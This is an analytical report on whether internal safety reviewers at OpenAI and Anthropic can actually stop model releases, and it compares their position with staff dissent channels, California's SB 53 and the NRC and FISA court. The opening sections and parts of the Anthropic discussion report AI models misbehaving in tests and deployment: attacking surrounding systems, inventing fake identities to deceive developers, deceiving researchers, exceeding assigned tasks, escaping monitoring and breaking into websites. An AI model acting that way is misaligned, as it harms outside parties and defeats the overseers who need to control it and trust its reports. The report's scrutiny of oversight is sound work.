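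In those weeks, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. For outside customers, it added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

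Readers can't tell which of these changes the advisory group asked for. In the system card's safeguards section, OpenAI wrote that a confidential internal report had informed the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. That sentence doesn't include any vote, condition or dissent. It reads most naturally as saying that the group also found the safeguards sufficient, but it would be just as accurate if the group had asked for another month of testing and the executives had decided against it.

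Outside tests have since raised questions about the launch. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. These findings, described in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), seem to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behavior concerning because the model attacked even though it was unsure whether it was in a simulation.

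A reviewer with full authority would have approved Astra if OpenAI's own tests had missed this behavior. The company acknowledged part of the problem six days after launch by revising the card to note that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI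 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quoted that phrase.

Jain is the only OpenAI employee whom Jackson names in connection with the decision. She explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, but this doesn't show that she made the decision. Her explanation is consistent with three possibilities: the advisory group recommended against the launch and the chief executive agreed, Jain's own department withdrew the model before the group met, or the model failed a test with a pass mark set in advance, leaving little to decide. The word "bar" fits the last possibility best, but spokespeople also use it loosely.

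The advisory group would have had grounds to object. Deception isn't one of the three areas the framework tracks, so a model that lies but has no dangerous abilities could fall outside it. For a model with Astra's hacking ability, though, the framework counts good behavior as a safeguard, so OpenAI can argue that the model is safe partly because it shows minimal signs of deception and reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1's test results would have undermined that argument, and the group could have found the safeguards insufficient under its ordinary rules.

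OpenAI told reporters that it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions while it worked on these failings. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 came from the same base, the September decision resembles the first round of the bargaining example, in which a reviewer refuses a proposal and the team returns with a stronger one. The best evidence that the decision had a lasting effect would be GPT-6.2's scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and a pass mark that OpenAI set beforehand. Without the pass mark, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

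In 2026, OpenAI also limited initial access to GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Approval from OpenAI's own reviewers would not have met that request, so the restriction was not an internal veto and doesn't belong on the list.

### Internal authority or outside pressure

These stops may be evidence that OpenAI's internal safety process has real authority, but executives may have been responding to a scandal, and the reviewers might have had little to do with the decisions.

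At first sight, the dates fit the scandal explanation better. The open-weight delay is the only stop listed in the year before the Hugging Face breach. In about two months after the breach, OpenAI paused training, slowed Astra and dropped GPT-6.1. It was also under pressure from Congress and the White House. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the breach. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, who supports it. The White House was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and it briefed some companies the same week that OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown.

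But OpenAI's models also became more capable over the same period. Astra was the first to reach Critical. Reviewers with real authority would have intervened more often once they had more to object to. The clustering of dates fits both explanations, so each case needs a closer look.

The training pause is the clearest response to an outside event, because OpenAI linked it to the breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. So nobody with the power to require monitoring had done so before the breach. The reviewers may have missed the danger too, or they may have raised it and failed to persuade the company. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can stop its own training, but no evidence that a reviewer could have made it do so a month earlier.

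The Astra slowdown is better evidence of internal authority. A test result triggered a rule that OpenAI had written more than a year earlier, under which the advisory group judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating, because Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though it found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' tests. In one, Astra built a working attack on the current version of a widely used browser in 41 hours, without expert guidance. Choosing the stricter rating meant more work and a later launch.

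OpenAI also appears not to have been acting on orders. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay. Even so, rating Astra below Critical in August 2026 would have been risky, because OpenAI would have had to explain that rating if the model had then broken into another company. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to look careful. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and that Anthropic had just insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

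The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence of internal authority, mainly because OpenAI gave up a major release the day before its annual developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. The reported problems came from the company's own tests rather than from an attack on an outsider. The launch was only weeks away, so the decision probably surprised at least some of the people working on it, as one would expect if the disagreement was real rather than staged. Jackson also doubted that OpenAI had cancelled the model for publicity, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

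Pressure could still have influenced the decision. Jackson lists several incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents targeted outside organizations. In one, they accessed Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. These incidents gave executives good reason not to release a model that lied and exceeded its instructions, whatever the advisory group thought.

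Pressure and authority can also work together. In the earlier example, the reviewer wanted safeguards at level 6, but the product team submitted 4 because the chief executive would accept it. If a public scandal makes the chief executive insist on at least 6, the team will submit 6. The reviewer then gets the level they wanted, although the rules and their powers haven't changed. An outsider might conclude that the reviewer had become powerful, but the improvement would last only as long as the chief executive remained worried.

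The 2025 rules give OpenAI's advisory group no veto, so its influence may depend heavily on how much executives fear the consequences of ignoring it. They had a lot to fear in August and September 2026. A better test would be a similar model with similar results at a time when executives had less to fear and a rival was about to launch.

The order of events inside the company would also help show whether the group affected the decision. If it recommended against GPT-6.1 while executives still planned to launch the model, the group probably changed the outcome. If executives decided first and the group endorsed the decision afterward, the group may have added little. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions, so it should have the relevant dates, and the outside assessors it has since let in might be able to check them.

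Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the model but finds it alarming that the company got to make that choice. He thinks governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not. His objection would apply even if the advisory group turned out to have real authority, since the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without them.

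## Anthropic's release decisions

Anthropic's main reviewer, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer, shares the release decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas OpenAI's main reviewers advise the person who decides. The officer and Amodei together approve Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk and the release plans that depend on them, so an objection from the officer should be enough to stop a release. No such objection has become widely known, although Anthropic has published its reasons for limiting, delaying or withholding several models.

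### Who can refuse a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing the most severe risks, sets the rules for its release decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and some that only its staff use. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. Afterward they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

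The Trust is a group of outsiders with expertise in fields such as economics and national security. When the economist Ben Bernanke was appointed in July, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and noted that the trustees own no equity in the company.

| | Ordinary Risk Report | Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Change to the policy itself |
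|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides with the officer | Must approve | Proposes with the officer |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Must approve | Proposes with the chief executive |
| Board of directors | Learns afterward | Must approve | Must approve |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns afterward | Must approve | Company must consult it |

The middle column covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, a kind of comparison with rival models that Google DeepMind's framework also allows. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by that comparison, the board or the Trust can block the report by withholding approval. If it argues instead that its own safeguards are good enough, neither has that power. The executives who make the case therefore have some influence over whether anyone else can reject it.

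The officer has strong formal authority, since the listed duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind.

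The procedure is also built around reports, which Anthropic doesn't time to its launches. With one report every three to six months, a complete log would have two to four entries a year. Each would cover several models, so an approval might hide a disagreement about one of them. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy is unclear on whether that analysis goes through the same steps.

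The Trust also has indirect power through the board, which can replace the chief executive. According to the 2023 description reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. This power is too slow to stop a launch, and it has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, to mean that the founders hold a special class of share and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

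### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, changed what the company had to do when safeguards weren't ready, but it is less clear whether it changed who decided. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version, in 2023.

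Under the earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong safety case that Anthropic can't yet match. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

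This probably reduced the officer's influence even if the formal power stayed the same. Before February, a reviewer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite a rule that required the company to stop. Now the reviewer would usually have to persuade Amodei that stopping was wise, or refuse to sign with no rule to cite.

The board and the Trust probably gained their vote on comparisons with competitors in the rewrite, because Anthropic had previously promised to keep its own risks acceptable whatever others did, and none of the later revisions lists the vote as new. In late April the Trust also gained the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of outside reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report and should request one next time.

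### Models that Anthropic limited or withheld

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection against theft of the model. Teams had been preparing them for a long time. An October 2024 post on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) describes the filters the company was already building, so they don't count as a modification required by a reviewer. The closer decision was whether to use the safeguards on a model that hadn't definitely crossed the threshold, and the published reason doesn't show whether the launch team proposed this or a reviewer insisted on it.

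Anthropic made a similar judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. A reviewer may have argued for the stricter finding and accepted the report as a compromise, but it is just as possible that everyone agreed.

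Anthropic then limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, mainly because of its hacking ability. In its risk report, Anthropic also discussed whether the model might act dangerously on its own. It called Mythos Preview apparently its best-aligned release to date but acknowledged that the model sometimes took concerning actions. Anthropic released the next model in two forms, which it described in an accompanying document. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

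The split could be a compromise between a product team that wanted a general release and a reviewer who wanted none. It could also be an ordinary business plan to sell a general product and a specialist one at the same time. Anthropic's stated reason, the model's powerful capabilities, is consistent with both explanations. An outsider would need to know what the product team first proposed before counting the split as a modification.

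In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was keeping a stronger model, which it called Model 2, for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company wasn't slowing development more broadly. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, but it was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of ability. Mowshowitz suggested that it might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. If it was specialized, Anthropic may have kept it internal without anyone proposing or refusing a release.

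In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Neither this withdrawal nor the limits the government requested on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an internal veto.

### The November pause

Anthropic's broadest delay came on November 30, 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced Amodei's explanation that "we" had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security. Amodei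 wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's rules probably didn't require the pause. Amodei described American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon match it. The decision also seems to have been a change of course. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. An internal objection or outside criticism could have changed Amodei's mind in those weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that former close allies in AI safety were increasingly critical of the company, and that its shares rose on the news.

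A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could know that the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and been due to use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is a fair reason to believe the pause happened, but an employee would have much less reason to reveal who first suggested the pause.

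### Disclosed mistakes and undisclosed disagreements

There is no well-known case of Anthropic's officer, board or Trust refusing a release, of the officer and the chief executive disagreeing over one, or of Anthropic identifying a reviewer who made a team change a model before launch. This is weak evidence that no such cases occurred, because the policy doesn't require the company to publish them. Anthropic must send internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust, but it doesn't have to include that criticism in the public version.

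In 2024 Anthropic admitted falling short of its own policy in four ways, including finishing one set of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The August 2026 report contained more serious admissions. Mowshowitz gave some of them their own headings, including training a model directly on misaligned behavior and letting unmonitored AI agents reach sensitive resources. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but was surprised that the company published them all.

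That openness may not extend to refusals. A company can admit a technical error without embarrassing a particular executive, but an account of an overruled objection would reveal, at least to insiders, who had wanted to go ahead. The registration statement may also be a source, since a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But securities rules don't require a count of internal reviews, and none of the ten main points that Mowshowitz took from the filing concerned a refused release.

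Readers can't tell from Anthropic's published reasons whether a reviewer forced a restricted release, because Anthropic would give a safety reason either way. If it did so 95% of the time in both cases, someone who began with even odds that a reviewer had changed the outcome would still have even odds after reading the reason. The team's first launch plan would be more useful. Suppose that plan proposed a general release in 90% of the cases that a reviewer changed and 10% of the others. Finding such a plan would then raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

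### Early safety work or self-grading

The best argument for Anthropic's reviewers is that they do most of their work long before a launch. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", commitments that make developers work urgently on safeguards. A team that knows the requirements early can meet them before the officer has a reason to refuse, as with Microsoft's early advice. The ASL-3 safeguards fit this account well, since Anthropic described them publicly about seven months before it used them. Teams also know the officer must sign off, which gives them reason to anticipate objections. On this view, a refusal would mean the early work had failed.

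Critics can answer that a company that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results will also produce few refusals. GovAI similarly argues that the Risk Reports and safety goals introduced in February still depend largely on self-reporting. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the level at which a heavily redacted report must go to outside reviewers. It also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons in May. It may have had good reasons, since it wrote that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." But if a company can adjust a threshold when a model comes close to it, the officer may never have to choose between following the rule and approving the launch.

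On May 14, 2025, about a week before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic might have made the same change without an upcoming launch. But if the security team couldn't have met the older standard in time, the change removed a reason to refuse the release, and the model would still be recorded as meeting its requirements.

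Self-review can also fail when everyone follows the rules. Mowshowitz pointed out that Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents. It has also let staff from the evaluator METR work inside the company.

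Mowshowitz's view falls between these two. He expects companies to reword a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act cautiously when a model is plainly risky and hasn't crossed one. He thinks Anthropic's recent release decisions look good given what was known at the time. If he is right, Amodei and Kaplan may have agreed on those decisions, and nobody has yet seen what happens when they disagree.

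The trustees are better placed than outsiders to say whether internal criticism has ever changed a release, because they receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report. They could publish the answer in a commentary like the one that ends Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote of that progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." A sentence from the trustees on this question would give readers evidence beyond the company's own account.

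## Staff escalation and what a quiet channel means

Anthropic's trustees can read internal criticism only if staff have voiced it. At any AI company, escalation counts are as hard to interpret as veto counts. A year without escalations could mean that people settle disputes early, that nobody sees a problem, or that staff fear the consequences of speaking up.

### How different companies reach the same count

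Suppose three imaginary companies each log three escalations in a year.

| Company | Concerns staff notice | Settled in conversation | Escalated | Dropped in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles disputes early | 40 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Rarely looks for problems | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Has frightened staff | 40 | 10 | 3 | 27 |

A log would show only the "Escalated" column, so its readers could not tell that the frightened staff had dropped 27 concerns the company needed to hear.

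Employees can also keep quiet without being afraid. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed the formal dissent procedures of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some NRC employees might hold back because they expected to suffer for dissenting, and others because they didn't trust the procedure to reach the right decision. A team that has watched its boss overrule an objection, as Google's reviewers did with Bard, might reasonably decide that raising another is a waste of time.

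Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the number of formal dissents can rise or fall "for good or bad reasons", so a change in the number doesn't measure whether the procedures work. They also thought nobody could measure how many disagreements staff resolve in their everyday work. If they are right, an outsider can't fill in the rest of the table even for an agency that keeps careful records.

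### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK had already reported the news on October 2 in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

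OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

The researchers gave their account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from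 material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and the material, and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the policy.

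The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared internal and external communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture that encouraged people to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. This implies that OpenAI had such a culture. They were well placed to know what it was like before they left, but less able to know how their former colleagues reacted afterward. Like OpenAI, they also have a stake in the dispute.

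Their letter was itself an escalation, since it went to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, but a count of concerns raised by current employees would leave it out.

### Reading the counts that come afterward

The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious whichever account is right. In its rules for staff dissent, the NRC (2023) defines a chilling effect as a condition in which an event or decision creates a reasonable perception that management is suppressing or discouraging differing views, or that raising one will bring reprisal. This definition doesn't require actual retaliation. Colleagues who don't believe OpenAI's account may keep quiet even if it is entirely correct, and the effect may be small if they accept it, even if the researchers are right.

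A quiet year after such an event is a stronger reason to suspect fear than a quiet year before it. Suppose that staff who feel free to speak would escalate twice a year on average, and frightened staff once every two years. If escalations arise independently, the probability of a year with none is about 14% when staff feel free to speak (e⁻² ≈ 0.14) and 61% when they are frightened (e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61). An empty year is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if staff are frightened. Someone who had put the chance of that at 20% would raise it to about 53% after an empty year, while someone whose estimate had already risen to 50% because of the dismissals would raise it to about 82%.

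Three escalations in the year after the dismissals would be reassuring on these assumptions, cutting the 50% estimate to about 7%. But the assumptions may be wrong, because fear can also push the count up. An employee who used to raise concerns over lunch may decide that only a written report offers any legal protection. The formal count would then rise because staff trusted informal conversations less. A fall from four to one would be equally unclear, since managers might have responded to the dispute by listening to concerns earlier.

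The dispute over METR also matters for outside evaluators. OpenAI has since let outside assessors in, but staff who aren't sure what they may tell assessors could say less than the rules allow. An assessor who heard few complaints, like a director reading an empty log, would not know whether staff had few concerns or were holding back. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff exactly what they may share with assessors, which would be useful even if its account of the dismissals is right.

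### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) requires large AI developers to have an internal channel for safety reports. The main provision is section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces.

A large developer must let certain employees report anonymously. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To report, an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's rules for developers.

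The company must then give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, though the section doesn't expressly forbid sharing it.

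A rule like this might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who learned of the India test by chance, but only if somebody had filed a report. The India test might not have qualified. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one involving the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025), and Rosie Campbell, who objected to the test, didn't consider the model very dangerous.

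The definition is still much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an employee could use the channel for a danger the company's rulebook doesn't cover. Timing may be a greater weakness. A report filed just after a quarterly briefing could take almost three months to reach the directors, whereas OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after it announced the slowdown.

The Act also forbids developers from retaliating against a covered employee, but only if the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe the information reveals such a danger or violation, which is a stricter test than good faith. The employee must also disclose it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so an employee who confided in one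 would probably have to rely on other laws.

In court, the employee must show that protected activity probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule suits disputes in which an employee has both raised a concern and broken a policy. A court deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider the chilling effect on other employees. Such an order doesn't stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

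Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year. Section 1107.1 doesn't require a company to publish how many reports it received. Directors who learn each quarter that there were none know more than the public, but they can't tell whether employees had no concerns or were afraid to report them.

### How the NRC handles formal dissent

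The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a formal channel for staff dissent for decades. Staff can object to a draft through the "non-concurrence" process, and to an established position by filing a differing professional opinion. The 2023 rules describe the procedure for differing professional opinions in detail.

An employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first, then files a form with the program's manager. The form describes the agency's position, the employee's view and the consequences of not adopting that view. The employee can propose reviewers. An employee who wants confidentiality can file through a manager who acts as a stand-in, but the program doesn't accept fully anonymous submissions.

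A panel, normally of three experts, then reviews the case. If the employee nominates anyone, the panel includes one of the nominees. Its chair can't be the employee's immediate boss or that person's boss. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel writes a report. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides the case, and can reject the panel's advice but must explain the decision in writing. An employee who loses can appeal to the NRC's top staff official or, in some offices, to the commissioners. In 2023 the NRC aimed to decide each case within 135 business days and each appeal within another 77.

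The arrangement has a weakness, since the head of an office judges complaints about that office's work. The panel and the appeal reduce this weakness, because an office head who wants to dismiss a good argument must record the dismissal in a file that others will read.

When a case closes, the file contains the employee's submission, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The employee can ask for the file to be published, but management decides whether to release it and what to redact. NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), for example, contains papers from a dispute over how the agency closed a generic safety issue, including a manager's response to the employee's appeal. Outsiders can rarely read that kind of exchange about an AI release.

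Some successful dissents never become public, however. If a manager quickly agrees with the employee, the employee can withdraw the submission, and the NRC keeps withdrawn files for internal use. The dissents that succeed most easily therefore leave the least public evidence, just as a board that influences a decision early leaves no veto on record.

The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. Employees had withdrawn one, and managers had issued 24 decisions. These totals show that the agency usually finished its cases, but not how often a dissenter changed its position, because a decision may favor either side. If an AI company's staff filed cases at the same rate, about 2.6 a year, roughly half of the quarterly reports to its directors would list none (e⁻⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52), even if the channel worked well.

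### Whether NRC staff were willing to use it

The NRC asked its staff about this and reported in 2014 that 15% would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. It found the figure encouraging but acknowledged that it had work to do. The 15% could still matter a great deal if those employees worked in the offices with the most serious disagreements.

Later reviews were more critical. In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent procedures for many years. Lochbaum (2018) concluded from it that the agency had a chilled work environment, in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Readers might discount his conclusion somewhat because he was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows the agency closely. Pedersen's study is harder to discount because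 she had managed the procedures herself. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) records that Lochbaum had requested the study under that Act, which doesn't cover private AI companies.

Harrison's review later that year collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed dissents mostly doubted that the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained that the procedures took too much staff time. A main reason people avoided the procedures was that they thought the procedures didn't work. Harrison expected the greatest improvement from using someone with an ombudsman's skills to prevent and resolve conflicts. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but didn't cover the others, such as those about reviewers' independence.

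In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It also began ranking each dissent by its importance to safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that staff used the program's two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, against thousands of decisions, and that many of the issues weren't very significant for safety. A faster procedure might encourage staff who dreaded a long dispute or discourage those who expect a hurried review, so a survey before and after the change would be more informative than counting dissents.

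The NRC also looks for fear among staff at the companies it regulates. In 2026 it sent a letter to Holtec, a nuclear company, after an inspection found a "Chilled Work Environment" (NRC, 2026). Inspectors who interview staff can find evidence of fear even when nobody has filed a complaint.

In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior members of the congressional committees that fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked it for every formal dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's response to each. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter. They could ask for something this specific because the NRC records dissents and must keep the case files on differing professional opinions for 30 years.

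## Review decisions made public outside the AI laboratories

Outsiders can also read the records of reviewers other than the NRC. A US surveillance court and a White House office publish the outcomes of the proposals they review, two researchers obtained the private minutes of eleven company boards, and Axon's AI ethics board made its advice to the company public. In each case, a count of refusals would give a poor idea of what the reviewers did.

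### The surveillance court's approval rate

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap or search suspected agents of foreign powers. Congress created it in 1978. Its eleven judges, who also sit on ordinary federal courts, work in secret and normally hear only the government's side.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied eleven of the 33,900 requests that agencies made from 1979 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*. For 2012, the Justice Department (2013) reported 1,856 applications, of which the government withdrew one and the court denied none. The court modified 40 applications, or about 2%, including one from the previous year's total, according to *2012 FISA Orders Up, National Security Letters Down, No Surveillance Request Denied* (2013),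 a summary by the privacy group EPIC. The Federal Bar Association (2016) gives a lower rate for 1979 to 2013, with 533 modifications in more than 35,000 requests.

A reader who saw only these figures would reasonably suspect that the reviewers approved requests without real scrutiny. Counting modifications as well as denials would not change that impression, because both are rare.

### What happened before the final application

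Reggie Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, explained in two letters to Senator Patrick Leahy why the official figures were misleading. The government normally has to submit a near-final draft of an application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge on duty. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can change the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

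The Justice Department's statistics covered only the final applications. If agents proposed to tap three phone lines and the judge thought the evidence supported only two, the government could file a final application for two. The judge would sign it, and it would appear in the statistics as an approval without changes. If the government gave up instead, the proposal would not appear in the statistics at all.

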